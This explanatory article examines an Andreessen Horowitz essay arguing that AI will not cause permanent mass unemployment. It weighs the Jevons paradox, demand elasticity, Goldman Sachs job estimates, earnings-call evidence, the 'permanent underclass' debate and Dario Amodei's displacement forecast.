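# Andreessen Horowitz's essay calling the "AI job apocalypse" a fantasy

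## The essay, its author and the fears it answers

*The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* is an essay by David George, a general partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). George published it on the firm's website on 6 May 2026. He heads the firm's growth investing, buying stakes in technology companies that already have products and customers, and he writes as an investor rather than an economist. The essay is about the fear that AI will put most people out of work for good and leave them in a "permanent underclass". He thinks this fear repeats the lump-of-labor fallacy, an old error about how economies work.

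The firm also sent the essay to its newsletter subscribers with a blunter subtitle, "No evidence, no imagination, no understanding of humans". A notice under the website version attributes posts of this kind to the individuals who write them and not to the firm. The distinction is thin in practice, because George mostly writes "we" and explains in a footnote that the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had covered the subject before and that "it was time for a refresh". According to the same notice, a16z has not independently verified information from third parties, including companies in its own funds' portfolios, which matters because the essay relies heavily on other people's charts.

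### What George denies and what he grants

George argues against a narrower claim than his title suggests. He denies that AI will produce "economy-wide, permanent unemployment", an idea he calls "unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history". His denial would still hold if AI raised unemployment for five years before it fell back, or if AI eliminated one occupation while others grew. He also makes a bolder prediction, that productivity gains should raise the demand for labor because labor becomes more valuable.

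George concedes that AI will eliminate some tasks and shrink some roles, and that there is already some evidence of this. He calls AI an existential threat to some jobs, and mentions customer service representatives and medical transcriptionists, two occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to decline. He expects "painful transitions", says that productivity gains may take time to work through the economy, and supports retraining. In the footnotes, he also concedes that demand for some goods does run out, since few households want a third car. Another footnote acknowledges that although most companies expect AI to have no effect on their headcount, the rest lean toward expecting cuts.

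George does not estimate how many people the painful transitions would hurt, or for how long. So a reader who expects ten hard years for office workers, followed by a recovery, disagrees more with his tone than with his claim.

He doesn't name any of the "doomers" he is arguing with either, but some people do hold the view. In November 2026 a clip circulated of Tao Lin, who had spent eighteen months on the safeguards team at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment* (Polemic Paine, 2026) reports Lin's prediction that paid work for humans will disappear, and that nearly all of the world's population will depend on welfare because nobody will ever hire them again. The economist Anton Korinek told *The New York Times* in February that if the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the work that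 people can do) succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the remark in Fortune magazine's report on the essay, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. (Fortune dates the essay to a Tuesday, but 6 May was a Wednesday.) A forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is better known, but it concerns only entry-level office jobs.

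### Four terms

The lump-of-labor fallacy is the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work done by a machine or a newcomer is lost to existing workers. Suppose new software lets the accountants in a town finish a tax return in half the time. Someone who concludes that half of them will lose their jobs is assuming that the town will never want more accounting than it buys today.

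Substitution means AI doing a task in place of a worker, and augmentation means AI making a worker more productive at a task the worker still does. The journalist Jasmine Sun gives an example of both in *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026). In a design department, a senior designer develops the brand's look and a junior designer draws illustrations for the company blog. An image generator lets the senior designer try out many more early ideas, which is augmentation. The blog's editors can now prompt the same generator themselves and no longer need the junior designer, which is substitution.

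Sun similarly compares two software companies. A startup with more planned features than it can build adopts an AI coding tool and keeps hiring engineers. A declining company adopts the same tool and cuts half of its engineers. She argues that whether AI augments or replaces people depends on the firm and the worker's position in it, and that developers cannot determine which happens by designing "tools" instead of "agents". This makes it hard to classify whole occupations as augmented or substituted, as George does when he cites estimates by the bank Goldman Sachs.

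AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work could be done, or is being done, with AI. A bookkeeper who handles invoices and records all day would score high, and a roofer would score low. The score doesn't show whether the bookkeeper will lose the job or do more of it with better software, and much of the disagreement over employment data comes from treating the score as if it did.

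### Where the "permanent underclass" came from

The word "underclass" was in use long before Silicon Valley adopted it. In American debates of the 1980s and 1990s, it referred to people who could work but lived on welfare, amid high rates of crime and drug abuse. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* describes that usage, and its author doubts Sun's statement that the term became common in the 1960s as a name for factory workers left behind by automation. Sun's account is the stronger one, because the economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word into American debate in *Challenge to Affluence* in 1963 and applied it to people whom economic change had shut out of work.

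The AI version of the "permanent underclass" idea has more than one source. Kyle Chayka, who introduced the phrase to a general audience in *The New Yorker*, traced much of the thinking to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, who predicted that AI models would be able to do an AI researcher's job. Aschenbrenner appears never to have used the phrase in public, according to *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, Pulsar's analysis of social media posts. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026), points instead to essays by Rudolf Laine, by a blogger called Philosophy Bear, and by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel.

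Laine's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) is the earliest firmly dated statement of the economic argument among the sources here. Laine argued that AI able to replace labor would make people less important to production relative to machines and other capital. Societies would then have less incentive to care about people, and those who already held power would become harder to dislodge.

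An undated essay on the forum LessWrong, *the permanent underclass*, sets out the argument in steps. Money does not reliably buy results at present, so a talented founder with little capital can beat a rich competitor, and people move up mostly through what they earn from work. Once AI labor is cheaper than human labor and easier to scale, the essay argues, money will reliably buy results. People will no longer be able to move up by working, and will stay in whatever class they occupied when the change came. The essay's advice is to accumulate as much capital as possible now, or to become very good at the social games that will decide status afterwards.

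Many young technology workers have taken the first half of that advice seriously. Pulsar connects the idea with founders working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. A viral "Normie Handbook for Escaping the Permanent Underclass", which The Argument criticizes, told ordinary employees to automate their own workflows before it was too late. The phrase "permanent underclass" has also been a running joke from early on. Astral Codex Ten unkindly suggests that comfortable people in Silicon Valley repeat it because they worry about failing to become oligarchs, while people who are actually poor have little reason to worry about permanence.

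Sun's reporting suggests that the joke reflects a real worry. *The New York Times* published her essay on 30 April 2026, six days before George's appeared, after she had interviewed more than fifty researchers, economists and policy experts. She wrote that many of the people she knows in the AI industry think the median person is in serious trouble. They told her so more readily in private than on the record, a detail that 格隆 (2026) repeated for Chinese readers in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* in December. Sun added that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario.

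As the phrase "permanent underclass" spread, people used it more loosely. Senator Elizabeth Warren used it in June to argue for a wealth tax and a tax on AI data centers. Pulsar found people applying it to Americans who had missed the chance of a cheap mortgage, which has nothing to do with AI. In China, IT之家's *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人：AI不会制造“永久底层阶级”，大家不必过度担忧* (2026) explained the term as meaning people who fail to get a job at a leading AI laboratory or to use the latest tools in their careers. These are different fears. A person can have steady work all his life and still be shut out of ownership, which evidence about unemployment would not show. George treats the "permanent underclass" and permanent mass unemployment as nearly the same thing. He addresses the fear of a rich few leaving everyone else behind only in a short passage, where he replies that the rich will create service jobs by spending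 their money.

### The firm's run of statements

Andreessen, who founded the firm with Ben Horowitz in 2009, first made the case three years before George did, in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (March 2023) and *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He returned to the subject on 28 March 2026 with a long text that he credited to Claude, and in early April he posted that AI job-loss narratives were "all fake". George does not go that far, and he lists occupations that are shrinking.

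Horowitz has argued mainly from history. Lichtenberg reports that on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* early in 2026, Horowitz pointed out that AI had been advancing since at least 2012, when the ImageNet image-recognition contest changed computer vision, and that the catastrophic job losses had not come. This is weak evidence, because the systems of 2012 could label photographs but not write software, and the lack of such losses in the decade after them is a poor guide to the effects of systems that can.

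In April, Horowitz spoke at an a16z conference in Utah. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A16z’s Ben Horowitz sees ‘AI anxiety’ consuming Silicon Valley founders*, quotes him predicting that the outcome will very likely be far better for everybody, because technology had destroyed most farm jobs and created others nobody foresaw. But Horowitz also considered a future in which companies have no people in them, and asked, "who's going to buy your software?" He meant the question to show that this extreme scenario was implausible, and said that past disruption had been subtler. If the scenario did come true, technology investors would lose the customers for their companies' software.

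Another general partner at the firm, Anish Acharya, took the same position in September, after George's essay, when he dismissed the idea of a permanent underclass as a dark and absurd fantasy. According to IT之家, he argued that about twenty influential companies compete at each layer of the AI industry, that several coding products have succeeded where people expected one winner, and that radiology is still hiring. The first two reasons concern competition among companies, so they are much more relevant to who gets to found or fund a successful business than to whether an office worker keeps a job.

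### What a16z stands to gain

The firm has a large financial stake in public acceptance of AI. In January 2026 Horowitz announced that a16z had raised just over $15 billion in new funds, including $6.75 billion for growth investing, George's department. Lichtenberg writes that the firm has billions of dollars invested across the industry, from companies that build AI models to startups that hope to use them to displace older businesses. He says fear about jobs could hurt those investments by creating pressure for regulation, slowing companies' adoption of AI and putting off consumers. In a Quinnipiac poll released in March 2026, 70% of Americans said AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier.

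The firm also has a political interest in the debate. It was one of the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political action committee that started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million and opposes AI laws it considers restrictive. One of Warren's proposals, a tax on data centers, would fall on the businesses that a16z finances.

Lichtenberg, who raises the conflict of interest himself, says it does not make the argument wrong, because the historical record and the papers George cites are real. He is right that a financial interest cannot make a valid argument invalid, but it can affect which studies an author picks and which risks he passes over. The remedy is to check his evidence against sources he did not choose. One reader who replied to the essay on the a16z newsletter similarly called the authors' financial exposure "not disqualifying" but a possible bias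 in which risks look urgent to them.

The AI industry has not always had an interest in reassuring people, either. *AI's permanent underclass problem* quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who wrote about a change in AI leaders' message on 5 May, the day before George published. In Smith's caricature, the industry used to tell customers that its product would put them and their descendants on welfare forever. Voters disliked this, and Smith thought it made sense for the industry to start telling people they would still have jobs. So there is some truth in George's phrase "unhelpful marketing", though a cynic could call his essay marketing too.

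### Replies to the essay

Sun answered George by name on 13 May. She accepts that cheaper goods have usually meant more demand and more jobs, and that software hiring so far fits this pattern. But she objects that more demand for a product need not mean more demand for people to make it. AI may learn new tasks faster than workers can retrain. She adds that demand itself could weaken if the gains go to a few people, because the very rich can consume only so much. She does not claim to know how AI will change work in the long run, and worries mainly about the next few years.

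The economists in Fortune's report were not replying to George. Korinek's remark was three months old, and Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was using the history of the spreadsheet to make an argument similar to George's. A City Journal article responding to Sun agreed with George on the economics, arguing that because people's wants are infinite, workers freed from one job can move to another. Its author sees the greater danger in the remedies, and fears that a universal basic income funded by AI would itself create a class of people who do not work.

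Unnamed readers who commented on a16z's newsletter edition were often more specific. Several agreed that the amount of work is not fixed but objected about the pace of change. One noted that American farming took most of a century to fall from a third of employment to under 2%, and cited a government survey from January 2024 in which 65.5% of long-tenured workers who had lost their jobs had found new ones, while 18.2% had left the workforce. Another questioned whether endless human wants lead to more work. Wants may be endless, this reader wrote, but they become demand only when people have income, and until now people whose work machines took over could move into jobs that required thinking.

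## The essay's case that cheaper thinking creates more work

George begins by agreeing with his opponents that "the price of cognition is collapsing". Cognition here means the thinking that lawyers, programmers, analysts and other office workers do for pay. Unlike his opponents, George expects customers to want far more of it once it is cheap, and the extra business to keep people employed.

### From cheaper thinking to new jobs

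Suppose an AI tool lets an architect draw up plans for a house extension in half the time. Each set of plans now costs less to produce, and if architects compete for customers, the price falls too. The plans also improve, because the architect can try ten layouts instead of two. Some homeowners who would have gone without an architect now hire one. Others would have hired one anyway and can spend the savings on a better kitchen or a holiday, which creates work for kitchen fitters and hotel staff. Some of the savings will also go to products that nobody could sell at a profit before.

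Rob Atkinson, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, describes in more detail than George does where the savings from higher productivity go. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2025), he argues that they return to the economy as higher wages, higher profits and lower prices, and that people spend the extra money, which creates other jobs. He expects most of these jobs to be in occupations that already exist, such as personal training.

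George puts more weight on jobs that nobody has thought of yet. He says that most of the jobs created since 1940 did not exist in 1940, and that in 2000 hardly anyone could have pictured an industry moving companies' computer systems to the cloud. He thinks robotics may be next, because AI can handle computing problems that used to make many robots impractical. He also reports that the number of new apps is growing by 60% a year. That figure is good evidence that people make more software when it is cheap to make, but poor evidence about jobs, since one person with an AI coding tool can publish several apps.

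George argues that new work can appear in the industry that AI made cheaper, or in any other industry where customers spend what they saved. He uses both cases without distinguishing them. The Jevons paradox, the best-known idea he uses as support, applies only to the first.

### The Jevons paradox

The paradox comes from *The Coal Question* (1865), by the English economist William Stanley Jevons. He argued that when steam engines got more work out of each ton of coal, steam power became cheaper, so industry expanded and burned more coal in total. Jevons thought this happened "as a rule". He called the belief that efficiency would reduce coal use "wholly a confusion of ideas", in a passage that Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* quotes. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called the argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons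 and The Coal Question* (2014).

"Jevons Paradox reigns supreme," George writes. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also cited the paradox that week while announcing AI tools for Wall Street. But whether the paradox occurs depends on how customers respond. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives the exact condition: total spending on a product rises after a price cut only if the price elasticity of demand is greater than one. Elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

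*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) applies the idea to companies using AI to evaluate things and warns that the analogy "should not be converted into a law". A company that already checks everything it wants to check will not buy many more checks just because they are cheap. George's case looks strongest for software, but *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats the size of the response there as an empirical question that productivity gains alone cannot settle.

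For cheaper thinking to create more work for office workers, AI must also make each hour of their work go further rather than supply the same thing without them. In George's own example, cheap fossil fuels put whalers and woodchoppers out of business but also led to the invention of plastics. The world used far more energy afterwards, but the whalers still lost their trade because they had been selling a rival fuel. Jevons's coal was different because the better engines still had to burn it.

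According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox predicts more demand for an occupation when two conditions both hold: demand for its work is price-elastic, and technology cannot easily replace the labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace another. The paper's example of low substitutability uses ρ = −1, which gives σ = 0.5.

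At that value, with equal weight on AI's contribution A and the human contribution H, output is 2/(1/A + 1/H). If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output to 1.33, and no improvement in AI alone can raise it above 2. The human contribution limits output, so a firm that wants to keep growing has to hire. If AI could fully replace the person, output could grow without limit and without hiring.

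The writer David Oks includes this condition in his optimistic case, in a passage that arachnemag quotes in *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*. Oks believes that demand for most of what people produce is much more elastic than people generally recognize, and that growth in demand will often absorb efficiency gains "as long as humans are complementary to the production process". George's essay would be stronger if it included that condition.

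### A worked example

Suppose a service needs 10 hours of labor per unit and customers buy 100 units a year. AI then cuts the labor to 5 hours per unit. If the price follows labor cost, it also halves, and the effect on total hours depends on the price elasticity of demand.

| Price elasticity of demand | Units bought | Hours per unit | Total hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | |
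| 1.5 | 283 | 5 | 1,414 | +41% |
| 1.0 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 5 | 707 | −29% |

With an elasticity of 1.5, output rises to 2.83 times its original level, because 2 to the power of 1.5 is 2.83. Each unit needs half the labor, so total hours rise by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 1.41 times its original level and hours fall by 29%. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives the general rule that when productivity rises by one percent, employment in the industry changes by the elasticity minus one, in percent. AI augments workers in every row of the table and replaces nobody outright, but total hours still fall in the last row.

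That last row is less damaging to George's case than it looks. Suppose labor costs $40 an hour, and customers who used to spend $40,000 a year on the service now spend about $28,300. If they spend the remaining $11,700 on other things that also consist entirely of $40-an-hour labor, they pay for 293 hours of work elsewhere, exactly as many as the service lost. The reverse happens when the elasticity is 1.5. Customers spend about $16,600 more on the service and, unless their incomes have grown, that much less on other industries. In this simple economy, the elasticity affects where people work but not how much work there is.

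So George does not need the Jevons paradox for his main claim about permanent unemployment across the whole economy. Bessen makes the same distinction when he writes that AI will eliminate jobs in industries whose customers already have enough, though not necessarily in the economy as a whole. George's claim does require that the money customers save ends up paying for other people's work. My example guaranteed this by assuming that every price consists of wages. That assumption would fail if people spent the money they saved on land or on things that machines make.

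The example also assumed that customers get the whole saving. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* argues that what matters is the total cost of a usable result, which includes integration and review as well as the price of running the AI. If AI fees and extra profit absorb some of the saving, the price might fall by 30% instead of 50%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, customers would then buy only 171 units, and total hours would fall by 15%, to about 854. The elasticity would have to be above 1.9 for the industry to avoid losing work. Atkinson replies to such worries that competition stops employers from keeping all the savings as profit. He is probably right about crowded markets, but in this calculation hours fall even though employers keep only part of the savings.

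### Does demand for thinking have a ceiling?

George concedes that when demand for a good has run out, higher productivity lowers costs without increasing output. But he argues in the same footnote that cognition is different. He thinks anyone who expects mass unemployment must believe that people have reached the limit of their demand for thinking, which he finds absurd when so much remains to be done in robotics, space, biotechnology and policy research.

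Bessen's research on manufacturing shows how demand for a product becomes saturated. People will pay a high price for their first set of clothes, but they buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. While most people cannot afford much cloth, each price cut leads to many new purchases. Once they have all the clothes and curtains they want, another price cut increases sales very little. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles grew nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth grew 100-fold, so the mills hired more workers.

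Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for motor vehicles from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. The same kind of progress that had created jobs in these industries then began to eliminate them. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports explain part of that fall.

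People buy specific things such as tax returns, contracts and drug trials, rather than cognition in general, and each has its own demand. A household files one income tax return a year whatever it costs. A writer in Fortune (2026) asked whether cheaper legal memos, financial models and consulting decks would release unmet demand, or whether firms were already getting about as many as they wanted. George's examples are all fields with enormous unmet needs, where Bessen's model predicts more jobs as long as AI leaves part of the work to people. George is probably right that total demand for thinking has no limit in sight, but that is little help to a payroll clerk, who cannot easily move into biotechnology.

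George is also wrong about what a pessimist must believe. Jasmine Sun's objection holds even if demand for thinking is endless, because AI may do the extra thinking. Bessen acknowledges that if a technology completely replaces the people in an occupation, demand for the product no longer affects their jobs. He considered complete replacement rare. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, he found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he was writing in January 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT, and he limited his analysis to the next 10 or 20 years partly because later AI might completely replace many more occupations.

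### Goldman Sachs on augmentation and substitution

George cites Goldman Sachs as evidence that the process is already under way, writing that the bank's estimated substitution effects are "more than balanced-out" by augmentation. But according to the bank's own summary, *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), which appeared twelve days before the essay, augmentation only partly offset the losses. Elsie Peng, the economist responsible for the estimate, calculated that AI had cut monthly job growth in the United States by about 16,000 over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, reports that substitution removed about 25,000 jobs a month and augmentation added about 9,000, a little over a third of the losses.

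George's sentence is the caption to a Goldman chart, which he introduces by saying that for every job at risk there are others that stand to benefit. A list of winning and losing occupations can support that remark but not a claim about totals, and the bank's totals suggest the opposite.

Peng estimated the effect on employment rather than counting individual jobs. She combined a score for how far AI could displace an occupation with an index, developed by economists at the International Monetary Fund, of how far AI complements the people in it. Bill collectors rank high for substitution, because AI can handle most of their core tasks, and construction managers rank high for augmentation. She then used a regression analysis to infer the effect on employment. Peng thinks the true loss is probably smaller than 16,000 a month, because her method does not fully capture hiring for data center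 construction or the extra demand that productivity gains create. The second gap matters a great deal because George's argument depends on that extra demand.

By June, Goldman had updated its estimate of the net loss to about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Joseph Briggs, another of the bank's economists, has given a range of 10,000 to 15,000. He also forecasts that AI will displace 9% of workers, or about 15 million people, who would have "to find new jobs", as the Miami Herald quotes him. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that Briggs expects many of the layoffs to come during a recession, because companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. These figures contradict George's caption but not his narrow claim, since displaced workers may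 find other jobs.

He has a better argument in another footnote, where he says that AI has probably created more jobs than it has destroyed once construction is included. In December 2026, Goldman estimated that construction employment linked to data centers had risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. Companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg explains that subtracting one number from the other would be wrong, because the layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies quietly never refill, and the construction work ends when the building is finished. The construction jobs also come from spending on building AI, so they would exist for a while even if cheaper thinking never raised demand for anything.

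### What earnings calls can show

George also reports that company managers mention AI as augmentation about eight times as often as substitution. The figure comes from quarterly earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss their results with investors. He uses it, fairly, as a sign of what management teams are focused on. The calls cover thousands of firms every quarter, so they are a good record of what executives want investors to hear.

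They are a much worse record of what has happened to anyone's job. In the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), Serdar Ozkan, Aakash Kalyani and Nicholas Sullivan examined about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 American firms and used a language model to classify roughly 911,000 sentences about productivity. By the end of 2025, about 15% of those sentences mentioned AI. About 95% of the sentences mentioning AI concerned future gains, and about 95% described productivity as rising. Both shares were roughly three-quarters for sentences that didn't mention AI.

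The study did not measure George's ratio of augmentation to substitution, but it suggests how to interpret that ratio. Most of what executives say about AI and productivity is a hopeful forecast. They also have good reasons to talk about augmentation, which sounds kinder to employees who may be listening. An executive who says that AI lets each support agent handle twice as many customers is describing augmentation, but the company may still hire no more agents. Counting mentions also gives a sentence about a pilot project the same weight as one about ten thousand jobs. Still, what executives say is somewhat informative, since Kalyani and another economist, Huiyu Li, found that firms with a positive tone about AI had substantially higher investment growth by 2025.

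National figures do not yet show the productivity gains that optimists expect. The St. Louis Fed economists cite growth of only 0.07% in total factor productivity, a measure of how much the economy produces from its labor and capital together, over the year to the first quarter of 2026. In March, Goldman found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between AI and productivity, though it found gains of about 30% in two uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). This limits what either side can claim from the recent past. George's argument starts with falling costs, and until costs have fallen across much of the economy, stable employment cannot show that demand made up for the labor AI saved.

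### Spending by the newly rich

George relies on precedent for his claim that the newly rich will create service jobs by spending their money. He says an earlier boom in such services led to a large rise in median wages and left everyone better off.

This spending would probably create some jobs, because personal services take a lot of labor and wealthy customers often want a person to provide them. But the number of jobs depends on how much of their income the rich spend and what they spend it on, and George estimates neither. A billionaire who hires a chef and a tutor but puts the rest of his money into land or computer chips creates far fewer jobs than a thousand families would by spending the same sum on restaurants and haircuts. Even if George is right about the jobs, his answer is unlikely to reassure people who fear a permanent underclass, because many of them would see a life spent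 serving the rich as part of what they fear.

### Andreessen's arguments in 2023 and 2026

George's firm had earlier defended the same conclusion with a different argument. In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, published in his pmarca newsletter in March 2023, Marc Andreessen left the usual economic arguments for later and argued that AI "is already illegal for most of the economy". He used a chart of price changes in a dozen sectors to divide the economy in two. In lightly regulated sectors, such as televisions, technology pushes prices down. In education, health care and housing, he argued, licensing rules, monopolies and government control keep technology out, and prices climb. The sectors with rising prices take up a growing share of the economy, and he thought they would eventually make up 99% of it. He concluded that AI could not cause general unemployment, even if the Luddites were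 right this time, because hardly anyone would be allowed to use it where most people worked.

Andreessen exaggerated when he said "illegal". By late 2026, a quarter of American business establishments were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Lichtenberg. But Andreessen was partly right, because a hospital can use AI for billing while the law still requires a licensed doctor to treat patients.

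He returned to the usual arguments three months later in his June 2023 manifesto. As summarized by Shin (2023) in *3 reasons why VC billionaire Marc Andreessen thinks ‘A.I. is quite possibly*, he rejected the lump-of-labor fallacy and argued that higher productivity would lower prices, leave people with more to spend and create new industries. If AI then took over the new jobs too, the cycle would repeat. The text he credited to Claude in March 2026 also relies on growing demand and new industries. It adds that human services become more expensive relative to machine-made goods, so a larger share of spending goes to the people who provide them. It also invokes comparative advantage, the principle that a party gains by doing the work for which it gives up the least other output, even if another party is better at everything.

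The March 2023 argument works only if regulation keeps AI out of most workplaces, while George's requires AI to spread, because otherwise costs do not fall and customers have no savings to spend. The two arguments therefore cannot both be true of the same industry at the same time, though someone could use each as a fallback for the other and claim that jobs are safe whether or not regulators block AI. Only George's argument implies that people will become better off.

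George's and Andreessen's arguments also conflict over what happens to the money people save. George writes that when food gets cheaper, people spend more on housing, health and education. Andreessen said that rules stop technology from lowering prices in those sectors. If Andreessen was right, some of the money AI saves people will go into higher rents and fees and pay for little additional work. The more the firm's political committee succeeds in stopping restrictive AI laws, the less the barriers Andreessen described in 2023 will protect workers, and the more workers will depend on George being right about demand.

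## The case that AI will displace workers faster than new jobs appear

George's more careful opponents agree with him that the amount of work is not fixed. But they doubt that people will get the extra work, because AI may learn to do it too or displaced workers may not be able to retrain in time.

### Carnegie's three premises

Tawil (2026) laid out this argument in *The AI Labor Debate*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, two weeks before George's essay appeared. He sorts writers on the subject into the "alarmed", the "patient" and the "excited", and puts Marc Andreessen among the excited. The alarmed expect AI to take over a large portion of white-collar work. Tawil says in one place that they expect this within roughly a decade, and in another within "just a few years". The difference matters because an accountant can retrain or retire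 given ten years' notice, but often can't given two.

According to Tawil, people who are alarmed rely on three premises: AI will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions within a decade or sooner, employers will prefer it and lay off large numbers of people, and new jobs will then be too few to make up for the losses.

People who expect mass displacement point to growing computing power, better training methods and recent test results as evidence that AI is becoming more capable. On 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval test, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. They also argue that AI is cheaper, since it works around the clock without health insurance or payroll taxes, while top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour. Tawil grants that people would still have to direct the systems and check their output,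 and that judges, therapists and construction workers are probably safe for now. He expects the harm in fields such as law to take the form of firms hiring fewer junior staff.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025) reported talking to scores of chief executives, all of whom were trying to work out when AI could replace workers at scale. This is hard to reconcile with the earnings calls George cites, where managers talk mostly about augmentation. Executives may speak more frankly to reporters than to investors, or they may have been describing plans that were never carried out.

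The third premise is the hardest to establish. Tawil illustrates it with a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Productivity rises and three jobs disappear. He rightly limits the example to industries where demand is relatively fixed, because the example leaves out what the shop's customers do with the money they save. People worried about job losses can reply that the savings may go to AI companies and their customers, who spend them on data centers and further automation, or that AI may be able to do the new jobs as well.

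The conclusion needs all three premises. If each were 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three are true would be about one in three. But the premises are connected, because AI that can do nearly every office task is more attractive to employers and better able to take the new jobs. Anyone confident about the first premise therefore has reason to be more confident about the other two.

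### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In an interview published on 28 May 2025, he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. He gave no probability for this outcome, and the five-year period ends in May 2030.

The two parts of Amodei's forecast, the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10% to 20%, are hard to reconcile. The American labor force is about 170 million people, and unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. About 10 million more people would have to be unemployed for the rate to reach 10%, and about 27 million more for it to reach 20%. If the whole increase came from losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and none of those workers found other work, there would have to be about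 20 million such jobs to reach 10% and 54 million to reach 20%. Fifty-four million is a third of all employment in the country, far too many to be entry-level office jobs. Unemployment would therefore reach 20% only if AI also displaced experienced or manual workers, or if people who lost their pay cut their spending and caused a slump. Axios reported no calculation behind either part of the forecast.

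Amodei has a financial interest in people believing that his product can replace workers. Axios noted that he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting the product, and he acknowledged that critics accuse him of hype. He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue each time someone uses a model, which would cost Anthropic money.

### Why he expects AI to differ from farm machinery

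In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) says outright that there is no fixed "lump of labor" and complains that some critics assumed he had fallen for that fallacy. His account of how machines changed farming fits George's argument. Better plows made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills took over whole parts of the job, but farmers became more valuable in the parts that remained. If machines do 90% of a job, he writes, people can do ten times as much of the other 10%, so the same labor produces ten times as much. Eventually machines did almost everything on the farm, and workers moved to factories and later to offices.

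He would still "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course. He thinks people recovered from earlier shocks because each machine could do only a small part of what humans can do, so workers could sell their other abilities. He gives four reasons why AI is different, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On The Adolescence of Technology* as speed, cognitive breadth, "slicing by cognitive ability" and the ability to fill in the gaps.

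Speed is the simplest. Farm machinery improved over generations, and AI has gone from poor to strong at many tasks within a few years.

In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Saanya Ojha argues that workers will find it harder to escape displacement by AI because it affects many kinds of thinking at once. When finance declines, people who worked in it usually move into consulting, operations or law, which call for similar abilities. AI is putting pressure on all of those fields at the same time, and it is also well suited to the new office jobs that would normally appear.

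Amodei uses "slicing" to mean that AI seems to be climbing from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top across a wide range of tasks. He says Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at coding. A weaver who lost his trade could learn another, but retraining for a different office job may not help a person whose general ability falls below the machine's. Amodei fears that such people could form an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'", as CXM World's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Discusses Customer Service Among AI Risks* quotes him. This underclass, which includes people who have jobs, is the closest he comes to the idea that George attacks.

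The last reason is that AI developers can find the tasks a model does badly and train the next model to do them better. Tasks that a new machine does badly have usually become the human part of the job. If developers fix these weaknesses quickly, the 10% of the job that was supposed to expand may shrink before anyone has reorganized around it. George's architect keeps her job only as long as homeowners need something from her that the software lacks, so this reason applies directly to his mechanism and is the most important of the four.

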